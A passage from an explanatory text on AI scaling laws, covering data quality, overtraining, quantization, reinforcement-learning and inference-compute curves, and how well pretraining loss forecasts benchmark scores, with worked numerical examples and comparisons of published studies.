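Developers also improve the training text, by collecting more of it and filtering it better. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how much this has helped. They took a published model recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. They could not compare losses, because a model tends to have a lower loss on test text that resembles its training data. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the improvement in data raised scores as much as using 12 times the compute would have, and the improvement in model recipes as much as using 3.7 times the compute. The two gains were mostly independent, since adding a separate effect for each explained 88% of the variation in scores.

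If better text cut the compute needed for the same result by a factor of 12 at every scale, it would only shift the curve. But the largest Llama 3 model used 3.8 million times the compute of these runs. Patel and Han suspect that data quality matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text along with the good. They also point out that strict filtering leaves so little text that a large model must train on it dozens of times. Their experiment hardly tests that problem, because a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP at Chinchilla's ratio uses about 6 billion tokens, and even the 2019 dataset had about 9 billion.

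Some evidence suggests that the gain is smaller at larger scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of each other. That comparison used different datasets, though, and the researchers who ran it claim a tenfold gain for their own dataset. Patel and Han also warn against treating the 3.7 as the whole value of model research, much of which has gone into keeping very large runs from breaking down.

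### Small models trained for a long time

To get a model that is cheap to run, developers often go far beyond Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter. The smallest Llama 3 model had nearly 2,000. This practice, called overtraining, leaves the loss curve in good order. Let M be the number of tokens per parameter. Then N = √(C/6M) and D = √(CM/6), and if both exponents in the Chinchilla formula are equal, substituting gives

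L = E + (αM^h + βM^(−h)) C^(−h)

where α and β are constants and h is half the common exponent. Changing M changes only the bracket, so on logarithmic axes the loss above the floor follows a parallel line.

A model trained with 32 times the best ratio of tokens to parameters has 5.7 times fewer parameters than the best model for the same compute. With the exponent of 0.3527 from the repeated-data example, its loss above the floor is 19% higher. Training with 2.7 times the compute at the same ratio removes that difference, and the resulting model is still 3.4 times smaller than the best model with the same loss.

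Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, tested the formula on a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens, or 640 per parameter. They predicted its loss to within 0.7% from five small runs that together used 300 times less compute, not counting an earlier search over 435 models for good settings. Only one of the five was overtrained. The formula has four constants, so a good fit to five runs is weak evidence for it. The prediction is stronger evidence because the large model was not used in the fit. Runs with only 5 tokens per parameter did not follow the trend. For models trained on filtered English web text, loss on German followed its curve well, but loss on computer code often did not.

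Gadre and colleagues left open whether overtraining still helps once a model is trained further, and Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found a case where it doesn't. They took saved versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one, meaning that they trained it further on a small set of examples of how to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. Afterwards it was about 2% worse on several standard benchmarks, roughly level with a version trained on half as many tokens. The pretraining curve was still correct, but it no longer predicted how well the model would perform after fine-tuning.

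Springer and colleagues think that long training makes the parameters more fragile. When they added random noise of a fixed size to small models, the damage grew with the length of pretraining, and beyond some point it grew faster than the models improved. The saved versions of OLMo-1B also differed in learning rate, which sets how far each training step adjusts the parameters, but the effect remained in the small experiments, which removed that difference. A model with 7 billion parameters showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens, but that may have been too few to reveal one. If the decline depends on the ratio of text to parameters, it would begin at about 17 trillion tokens for a model of that size.

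### Fewer bits per number

Developers also round, or quantize, the parameters of a finished model, storing each one in fewer bits so that the model takes less memory. In *Scaling Laws for Precision*, Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024) trained 465 small models to measure the effect of low precision during and after training.

During training, low precision acts like a smaller model. With P bits per parameter, the effective size is N(1 − e^(−P/γ)), where γ is a fitted constant. At a given precision this multiplies N by a fixed factor, so the curve only shifts. Rounding after training adds a term:

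δ = K (D^g/N^h) e^(−P/c)

where K, g, h and c are new fitted constants. The added loss grows with the amount of training text, while the data term B/D^b shrinks. The total is lowest where gδ equals b × B/D^b, and any text beyond that point makes the rounded model worse. Kumar and colleagues saw this happen in their most overtrained models. They checked the combined law on models of up to 1.7 billion parameters.

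The amount of training text may be the wrong variable for predicting the damage from rounding, as width was for the thin silicon wires. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) examined open language models and found that this damage jumps when the learning rate falls near the end of training, regardless of how much text the model was trained on. If so, a developer could reduce the damage without using less text. For instance, averaging the parameters of several runs gave a smaller rounding error than any single run.

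*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI* (Lu, 2026) argues that lower precision and better network designs reduce the resources needed to move along the curve but leave the curve unchanged. The paper treats compute in a scaling law as an abstraction, the work that a standard version of the model would require. This works for any change equivalent to multiplying compute by a constant. It cannot explain Kumar's rounding term, which makes more training harmful, and it does not easily explain methods whose advantage depends on scale.

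### Small tests can pick the wrong method

Researchers compare two training methods by how many times as much compute the old one needs to match the new one's loss. If the loss above the floor falls with compute C as C^(−p) for the old method and C^(−q) for the new one, this ratio is proportional to C^(q/p − 1), where C is the new method's compute, so it is constant only if the exponents are equal.

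Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design that passes a running memory from one token to the next. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. By contrast, reversing four of the main changes made to the Transformer since 2017 left its exponent almost the same, so those improvements mostly shift the curve.

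Their curves imply a 352-fold gain from replacing LSTMs with early Transformers when extended to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical large budget for 2023. This number deserves little confidence because the largest model they trained had only 29 million parameters. Training a model of that size at Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters takes about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the curves are extrapolated by a factor of around 100,000. They acknowledge that the exact multipliers are sensitive to the LSTM's exponent and that better settings might narrow the gap. Their finding that the Transformer's advantage grows within the range they measured is better supported.

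A method that helps at large scale can even look harmful in a small test. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, in which mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token, gives a gain of 1.1 times at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times at 10²⁵. If each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by the same amount, that amount is 1.29. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the largest budget in Patel and Han's experiment, the multiplier would be 0.85, which is a loss, and a developer who tested the method there would reject it.

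Lovelace and colleagues observed that the better of two weight decay settings changed as compute increased. For models limited to 500 million unique tokens, the usual setting gave a perplexity of 18.5 at 10¹⁹ FLOP, and a setting ten times as strong gave 18.8. At 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the usual setting gave 18.2 and the stronger one gave 16.6. Their fitted law had put the crossover at about 10¹⁹ FLOP.

Estimates of how fast methods improve also depend on scale. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. It calculates that the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, a gain of about 3.3. If it instead tries the 2026 methods at the 2025 budget, the gain is 2.5. The larger figure includes the benefit of using the new methods at a larger scale. To calculate it, the company must also extend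 the curve for its 2025 methods to ten times the compute of its 2025 model.

A developer can reduce the risk of choosing the wrong method by testing each one at several sizes and comparing the slopes. But the slopes depend on the assumed loss floor. Gundlach and colleagues subtracted a floor of 1.9 from every loss, and in the earlier comparison of normalisation layers by Lourie and colleagues, changing the assumed floor reversed the ranking. A predicted crossover is much more convincing after someone has trained both models beyond it, as Lovelace and colleagues did.

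## What happens when reinforcement learning and inference compute do more of the work?

New text, longer training and lower precision all affect pretraining loss. Since 2024, however, developers have made much of their progress after pretraining, by using RL on problems with checkable answers and by letting the finished model work through a problem in a long chain of thought before it answers. The Chinchilla formula covers neither method, so a developer can predict pretraining loss correctly and still badly misjudge what the model will be able to do.

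### The same loss, different scores

The clearest evidence comes from comparing GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with o1 and o3, the reasoning models that followed it. Kaplan published the comparison in December 2026, using Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the main figures, and a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives them in more detail:

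| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies measure loss on different text, so only losses from the same company are comparable. From GPT-4o to o3, the loss fell by 0.002 and the score rose by 22 points. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, the loss fell 14 times as much, but the score rose by only 10 points. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain to RL. If scores on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI follow an S-shaped curve through the two points given earlier for the public ECI, a rise from 127 to 149 would take a model from about 2% to about 68%. Epoch AI's public index gives similar values for the reasoning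 models, 142.7 for o1 and 147.1 for o3.

RL could not have changed these losses, because developers measure them on the pretrained model before RL begins. Yet models with almost the same loss at that point ended up with very different abilities. Similarly, heat treatment can multiply the stress at which a steel bar yields while leaving its stiffness almost unchanged, so an engineer who measured only stiffness would miss the difference. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss usually indicates the least it will be able to do, but not the most.

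This is a regime shift in the relation between loss and ability. The scaling law for loss did not fail, and it may have predicted the loss of o3's pretrained model very well. But a curve of ability against loss, fitted to models trained with little RL, would have wrongly predicted that o3 was about as capable as GPT-4o.

The shift probably reached different companies at different times. The pseudonymous AI writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025, and asks whether large-scale RL explains both. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify as it has in mathematics and programming.

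### A curve with a ceiling

Developers would like to forecast the gain from RL as they forecast loss. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip) looking for a curve that would let them do so. In most experiments they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They held out 1,000 problems, had the model attempt each one 16 times after every 100 training steps, and recorded the pass rate, the share of attempts that were correct. The results fitted

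R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R is the pass rate after RL compute C, R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

For their best recipe, called ScaleRL, Khatri and colleagues estimated a ceiling of 0.61 and a B of about 2. Suppose that the model starts at 0.30 and reaches the midpoint after 2,000 GPU-hours (both numbers are invented):

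| GPU-hours | Pass rate | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.362 | |
| 2,000 | 0.455 | 0.093 |
| 4,000 | 0.548 | 0.093 |
| 8,000 | 0.592 | 0.044 |
| 16,000 | 0.605 | 0.013 |

The formula still contains a power law. Rearranging it shows that the gain so far, divided by the gain still to come, equals (C/C_mid)^B. Well past the midpoint, the distance to the ceiling shrinks as C^(−B), much as loss approaches its floor.

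The ceiling is also hard to estimate from small runs, for the same reason as the floor. Well below the midpoint, the gain is approximately (A − R₀)(C/C_mid)^B. Suppose B is 2 and a second curve has twice the total gain and its midpoint at 1.41 times the compute. At a tenth of the first curve's midpoint, the two gains would differ by only 0.5%. A developer needs data from around the midpoint or beyond to tell the curves apart.

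Khatri and colleagues tested the formula by fitting it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, then continuing the run to 100,000. They did the same with a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, fitting the first 16,000 GPU-hours and continuing to 45,000. In both cases the later results followed the predicted curve closely, but the extrapolation factors are only 2 and 2.8, compared with about 10,000 for GPT-4's loss. Both predictions were also for runs already under way, which are easier to predict than new ones.

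Doubling the compute is an especially weak test near the ceiling. In the invented example, going from 8,000 to 16,000 GPU-hours adds 0.013 to the pass rate. When Khatri and colleagues repeated ScaleRL three times, the estimated ceiling varied by about 0.02 in either direction.

### What moves the ceiling

The curve is probably more useful for comparing RL methods, because it separates those that reach a higher ceiling from those that only reach the same ceiling faster. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Replacing the rule that turns rewards into parameter adjustments also raised it considerably. So did larger batches (more problems per adjustment) and a longer permitted chain of thought. Because these last two changes slowed early progress, a developer who judged them by a short run would have rejected them.

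Other choices mainly changed the speed. These included how the researchers averaged over attempts, rescaled rewards, and divided work between the chips that generated answers and the chips that trained on them.

But the same change can affect the ceiling in one recipe and only the speed in another. Khatri and colleagues started from the complete ScaleRL recipe and undid one choice at a time, and the ceiling stayed nearly the same each time. Restoring the older rule for adjusting parameters, which had lowered the ceiling in the earlier comparison, now mainly reduced B from 2.01 to 1.77. The ceiling depends on the whole recipe, so the effects of separate changes can't be added up.

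The ceiling also depends on the pretrained model. Scout had a much higher ceiling than the 8-billion-parameter model and overtook it with a sixth of the RL compute. One likely reason is that RL relies on differences in reward between attempts. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem has a 15% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, but a model with a 0.01% chance has only a 0.16% chance. A better pretrained model would solve more problems often enough to learn from them.

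Developers can also do this deliberately. *CoScale-RL* (2026) describes a method that collects more worked solutions to problems the model cannot solve, trains the model on them until it sometimes succeeds, and then uses more RL compute on those problems. If such methods work widely, a fitted ceiling is the limit of one training recipe with one set of problems, and a developer may be able to raise it.

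### Reinforcement learning in games

*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) presents a rival curve that has no ceiling. Zheng and colleagues trained small networks to play two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. The average game score did not extrapolate well, because a game's points need not rise smoothly as a network learns, so they used Elo, the rating system from chess. They compared every pair of trained networks on the same set of game levels, counted the higher score on each level as a win, and calculated ratings from the wins.

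Elo rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, gaining 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax for each tenfold increase. On the usual Elo scale, a network with ten times the compute of another would beat it on about 80% of Starpilot levels. Predictions from the fitted laws were accurate at up to 100 times the compute, and a network trained according to those laws with 10¹⁹ FLOP set a record in Craftax.

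The two curves are more alike than they look, because the S-shape comes partly from scoring models on a scale that ends at 100%. Elo measures the logarithm of the odds of winning, which has no upper limit. If the pass rate in Khatri's formula started at 0% and had a ceiling of 100%, the logarithm of its odds would also rise in a straight line. The formula's substantive claim is that the ceiling can lie well below 100%.

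Zheng and colleagues nevertheless argue against expecting scaling laws for every RL task. In RL, unlike in pretraining on fixed text, the model's own behaviour determines what it learns from next. In part of the Craftax range, the best network size fell as compute rose, contrary to the overall trend. They connect this to ray interference, a known problem in which progress on one skill holds back learning of another. They also left the smallest Craftax budget out of some fits because it broke the pattern. Khatri and colleagues found recipes that became unstable after about 4,000 GPU-hours, so a run that starts smoothly can still depart from its fitted curve.

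### What a straight line costs

When OpenAI introduced o1 in 2024, it published two charts of the model's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition. Accuracy rose with RL compute in one chart and with inference compute in the other, and both trends looked like straight lines.

Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), an essay by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, explains why these lines are less impressive than they look. The horizontal axes are logarithmic, so a steady rise in accuracy takes exponentially more compute. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, estimates that 100 times as much inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, and that the line for RL was about half as steep. These slopes imply the following costs:

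| Accuracy | Relative inference compute | Relative RL compute |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 1 |
| 40% | 4.6 | 22 |
| 60% | 22 | 460 |
| 80% | 100 | 10,000 |

If an answer costs one cent at 20% accuracy, it costs one dollar at 80%. Going from 20% to 40% adds less than four cents, while going from 60% to 80% adds 78 cents. A user pays the higher price for every question, whereas a developer pays for RL once.

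The factor of 10,000 for RL is a rough estimate. Ord also reads the RL chart as a rise from 33% to 66% for 100 times the compute, which would make the factor for a 60-point gain about 4,300. A later OpenAI chart, which covers o1 and o3, shows a rise from about 26% to 88% for 10,000 times the compute, which implies a factor of about 7,000. On all three estimates, RL needs far more additional compute than inference for the same gain in accuracy.

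### Trying again and again

Repeated attempts can produce the same kind of line. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 20%, eight attempts raise the chance to 83%. That is a much faster gain than o1's, but a benchmark also contains problems that the model almost never solves, which slow the overall gain.

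Suppose a model's chance of solving a benchmark problem in one attempt varies across problems from 1 in 2,000 to certainty, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The expected share of problems with at least one correct answer is 13% after one attempt, 38% after 10, 68% after 100 and 93% after 1,000. Each tenfold increase in attempts adds 25 to 30 points, close to the 30 points in o1's inference chart, although the model learns nothing between attempts.

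Forethought's essay makes this comparison with published results from repeated sampling, which also look straight between about 20% and 80%. Ord guesses that o1 does better than brute force but says that the chart alone provides little evidence. One difference favours o1, because its accuracy counts a single final answer, whereas repeated sampling succeeds only if someone can pick out the correct answer among hundreds of wrong ones. Picking the answer may be easy for code with good tests, but it may be as hard as answering when the question is a difficult medical one.

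### How much of the gain comes from longer reasoning?

RL and inference compute are difficult to separate, because RL teaches a model to make use of a longer chain of thought. Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, tried to separate them for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. He assumed that Anthropic had built it from the pretrained model behind Claude 3.6 Sonnet, and compared the older model with what the newer one would score using equally long answers. The difference is the gain from RL at a fixed length. He attributed the rest to longer reasoning:

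| Benchmark | Gain at fixed length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Kaplan's later figures are consistent with Ord's assumption, since both Claude models have a pretraining loss of 0.279. But the older model would not necessarily have gained as much from simply writing more, because the newer model needed RL to use reasoning up to 30 times as long. The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 likewise reflects both the RL and the longer reasoning it made possible, and the ECI does not separate the two effects.

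Ord expects that RL will soon stop providing gains for little extra compute, because its share of training compute has grown and because performance improves more slowly with RL compute than with pretraining compute. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL compute raises the total by only 9%. If RL already uses as much as pretraining, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thinks xAI's Grok 4 had reached this point by July 2025. He estimates that matching the gain from a 100-fold increase in pretraining compute would take about a million-fold increase in RL compute. In November 2025, he forecast that RL might bring another jump or two in reasoning before further scaling became too expensive.

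Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that the estimate rests on a few points read from charts without full axis labels. It also notes that better algorithms change the slope. In Khatri's experiments, ScaleRL rose more than twice as steeply as GRPO, a widely used earlier method. Epoch AI also estimates, very roughly, that the inference cost of a given level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Between April and December 2025, the number of output tokens needed to score about 27% on the benchmark FrontierMath fell from 43 million to 5 million, and the cost fell about threefold.

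Ord also assumed that progress in pretraining had stalled, but Cotra and Denain find that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176 on Anthropic's index in November 2026, 27 points above o3, but it also had a much lower pretraining loss, so the gain does not show whether the returns to RL have held up.

### Do the curves combine?

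The S-curve for RL has a better claim to be called a law than the straight lines for inference. Khatri and colleagues found the same shape with several recipes, with two models, and with joint training on mathematics and code. The curve also has a variable, C/C_mid, that shows how close the limit is, as stress divided by yield stress does for steel. However, its regime of validity is narrow. The main fit covers 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, about 1.5 orders of magnitude, for one model and one set of problems.

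The held-out problems also came from the same collection as the training problems. In runs with small batches, the pass rate on them kept rising after scores on outside benchmarks had stopped improving, so the S-curve for the held-out problems would not have predicted that plateau.

OpenAI's charts cover about two powers of ten for inference compute and four for RL. They show finished results, and OpenAI published no forecast of them. The inference line must bend before the benchmark score reaches 100%, and Ord notes that some combinations of model and benchmark level off below 80%.

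No one has yet published a tested formula that combines these curves with the pretraining law for language models. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) points out that pretraining laws take the later use of the model as given, while laws for later training take the starting model as given. The paper studies the two stages together in chess, where models first learn from human games and then improve through RL, and a computer can check every move. Khatri and colleagues leave a law that covers pretraining compute, model size and RL data to future work.

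Such a law would have to predict how R₀, A, B and C_mid change with the pretrained model, and then how accuracy changes with the length of the reasoning. Scout, the larger of Khatri's two models, has the higher ceiling, but two points cannot establish a curve, and Scout also differs from the smaller model in design. For now, a developer who changes the pretrained model has to start the RL run before predicting its final performance.

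## Does a predicted loss tell us what a model will be able to do?

Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning can raise a model's scores without changing its pretraining loss. Even without either, a perfect forecast of a pretrained model's loss would not be enough to predict how it will do on a test of science questions, because the developer would still have to convert the loss into a score.

### Two routes from compute to a score

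Researchers call such tests downstream tasks, and they forecast scores on them in two ways.

In the two-step method, the developer first forecasts the loss with an ordinary scaling law, then fits a second curve from loss to score and reads off the score at the predicted loss. The second curve is usually S-shaped, because scores start near the level of guessing and end near 100%. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta forecast a Llama 3 exam score this way, using the loss on the correct answers to the test questions instead of the average loss on ordinary text.

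The direct method leaves loss out and fits scores against compute. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, use

−ln Q = A/C^α

where Q is the share of questions the model gets right, C is training compute, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests they first rescale the score so that guessing counts as zero. With four options, a raw score of 40% becomes (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75, or 20%.

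In the two-step method, any error in the predicted loss carries over into the predicted score. Suppose that in the middle of the S-curve the score rises by 50 points when the loss falls by 0.1. An error of 0.01 in the predicted loss, about half a percent for a model like Chinchilla, then changes the predicted score by five points. The S-curve may also be wrong, especially at losses that no earlier model has reached.

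The direct method requires only one fit, which leaves less room for error, but it gets no useful information from models too weak to beat guessing. Such a model scores about 25% on a four-option test however close it is to being able to answer, even though its loss on the correct answers may already be falling.

### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected cases in which scores stayed near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rose sharply. GPT-3 models, for instance, failed almost all simple arithmetic problems until they had about 13 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extending the smaller models' scores could not have predicted it.

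Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the choice of metric often produces the jump. Many tests give credit only when the whole answer is right. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and the model gets each one right with the same probability, independently of the others. Its chance of getting the whole answer right is that probability to the tenth power:

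| Accuracy per token | Average number of correct tokens | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 0.65 | 6.5 | 1.3% |
| 0.80 | 8.0 | 10.7% |
| 0.90 | 9.0 | 34.9% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 59.9% |

When accuracy per token rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the score for whole answers rises from 11% to 60%. An equal rise in accuracy per token from 0.50 to 0.65 adds only about one point to the score. Even that gain would be hard to detect on a small test, since a model with an accuracy of 0.50 per token would score zero on 100 such questions about nine times in ten.

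When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many tokens of each answer were wrong, the jump in performance became a steady improvement. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two metrics that give all-or-nothing credit.

The ten-token example also suggests why Krajewski's formula might work. In that example, −ln Q is exactly ten times the loss per token, so if that loss falls towards zero as a power law in compute, −ln Q does too. With an exponent of 0.3 (an invented value), raising Q from 11% to 60% would take about 130 times the compute.

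### What a smoother metric leaves unexplained

A user who asks for a sum needs every digit to be right, so the jump in the last column is a real change in how useful the model is. Partial credit makes the change easier to predict, but we still have to forecast when accuracy per token will reach 0.95. The table also assumes that errors are independent. If the model instead got either all ten tokens right or all ten wrong, the score for whole answers would equal the accuracy per token and rise from 80% to 95%. Real tasks lie somewhere in between, and the average accuracy per token does not show where.

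Multiple-choice tests have a different problem, because the score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose the correct option's probability rises from 0.02 to 0.03, while a wrong option's rises from 0.01 to 0.04. The loss on the correct answer falls, but the model now chooses the wrong option. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports that Schaeffer and colleagues later gave this as a reason why forecasting scores has remained difficult.

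Some jumps in performance also remain when the metric is changed. In their 2026 paper on small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues conclude from earlier research that careful metrics reduce the irregularity but don't eliminate it. An ability might really appear only once the loss falls below some threshold, which is possible under the skills model of Michaud and colleagues.

### Tests of the forecasts

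Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI registered a forecast of its performance on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, using only information available before training began. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them, and fitted a power law to the average logarithm of the pass rate. The smaller models had at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The published chart shows the third-easiest group, for which the forecast was very accurate.

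The hardest problems were difficult to forecast because the method used the logarithm of the pass rate. If a small model never solves a problem, its measured pass rate is zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. OpenAI could therefore make good forecasts only for problems that several small models sometimes solved. This excludes abilities that small models lack entirely, which Wei and colleagues called emergent.

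Meta's two-step forecast for ARC Challenge, a multiple-choice test of school science, extrapolated over nearly four orders of magnitude of compute and only slightly underestimated the largest Llama 3 model. But Meta extrapolated the S-curve relating loss to accuracy over a much shorter range, because it fitted the curve partly to older Llama 2 models. The largest of these had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which takes about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, so the largest Llama 3 model used only about 45 times as much compute. The Llama 3 model also scored above 90%, where the curve is flat and an error in loss has little effect on the predicted score.

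In a broader test, Krajewski and colleagues fitted their formula to runs of between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and used it to predict how runs up to 6.7 times larger would score on 12 benchmarks. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for the broken scaling law of Caballero and colleagues. The largest error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In a separate comparison, the direct formula was off by 1.5 points on average, and two versions of the two-step method were off by 4.4 and 4.7. On ARC Challenge, a two-step curve fitted the small runs better than the broken scaling law but predicted the large ones worse. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the two-step method's worse predictions to errors that compound from one step to the next. Meta may have avoided much of this compounding because it had larger models with which to fit the upper part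 of its S-curve.

The most pessimistic result comes from Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They plotted scores against loss for the 46 tasks on which Gadre and colleagues had tested their models. As loss fell, scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse, changed direction, scattered widely, jumped, or showed no trend.

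### Why the results differ

These results conflict less than they seem to. Lourie, Hu and Cho called a task predictable only if its score followed a nearly straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. They counted an S-shaped rise, which is hard to extrapolate from its flat early part, as a "breakthrough". Krajewski's formula produces S-shaped curves, and two of the benchmarks it fits, ARC-Easy and HellaSwag, visibly have that shape.

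The studies also chose different tasks and models. Krajewski and colleagues used 12 popular benchmarks and fitted only runs that scored at least five points above guessing. They acknowledge that the fits can be brittle below an amount of compute that varies by task. Lourie, Hu and Cho kept every task, including those on which the models had barely begun to improve. In one set of models, scores on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend because the models' losses were too similar, but a trend appeared in another set with a wider range of losses.

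Small differences in procedure matter too. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, rose steadily as loss fell in one set of models but went up and down in another. The two research teams had given the models different numbers of answer choices, among other differences. Krajewski and colleagues kept most such details fixed, which makes their forecasts more accurate but narrows the conditions under which we should expect them to hold.

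Gadre and colleagues found a smooth relation between loss and the average error over many tasks. Averaging partly cancels the irregularities in single tasks. A developer can therefore predict an average score well without knowing which individual tasks the model will do well.

On this evidence, we can realistically expect an error of a few points on a familiar benchmark if the training recipe stays fixed, small models already score better than guessing, and the new run uses less than ten times the compute. The GPT-4 and Llama 3 forecasts extrapolated much further, but each published success covers one carefully chosen test.

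### When equal loss means equal ability

The two-step method assumes that models with the same loss have the same abilities. According to Lourie and colleagues, this holds remarkably well when the models were trained on the same text, even if they differ in size, design and tokenizer. A developer who changes only the model can therefore compare versions by their loss, even without knowing in advance which abilities a model with a given loss will have.

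When models are trained on different text, which ones do better at equal loss can depend on the text used to measure the loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on two public collections, C4 and RedPajama, using CoQA, a test of questions about a passage. The RedPajama models did better at equal loss on web text, but the C4 models did better at equal loss on computer code. The models and their CoQA scores were the same in both comparisons. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models only on C4, scores on general questions improved predictably, but scores on code and mathematics stayed near the level of guessing.

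Loss also depends on how confident a model is. Suppose a model answering yes-or-no questions always gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.70 and is right 70% of the time. Its loss is 0.61. A second model gives its preferred answer 0.95 and is right 75% of the time, but its loss is 0.79 because confident mistakes add so much. A developer who chose by loss would pick the less accurate model. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves more generally that a more confident model has the lower loss only if its accuracy rises enough to match.

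Averaging over tokens also discards information. Hu and colleagues trained one version of their neural predictor on only a run's earlier test scores. Adding the average probability the model gave to tokens of ordinary text made the predictor less accurate on eight of ten benchmarks. A version that received the probabilities of individual tokens was the most accurate of the three on all ten. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* extrapolated the ARC Challenge score of an open model, OLMo-3-7B, during its training. The typical error was 13 points for an exponential curve based on loss and 7 for an S-curve based on loss. A proxy that drew on how often the correct token was among the model's top three guesses reduced the error to 2 points.

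Loss probably predicts scores best on tests that resemble the training text. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) argues that when a low training loss comes with high benchmark scores, the benchmark must be statistically close to that text. If so, the fact that loss predicts scores on today's benchmarks is weak evidence that it will predict performance on unfamiliar work.

Finally, the conversion from loss to score goes out of date as developers improve the later stages of training. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* compares 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed pretraining loss, their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0).

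### Learning from models that already exist

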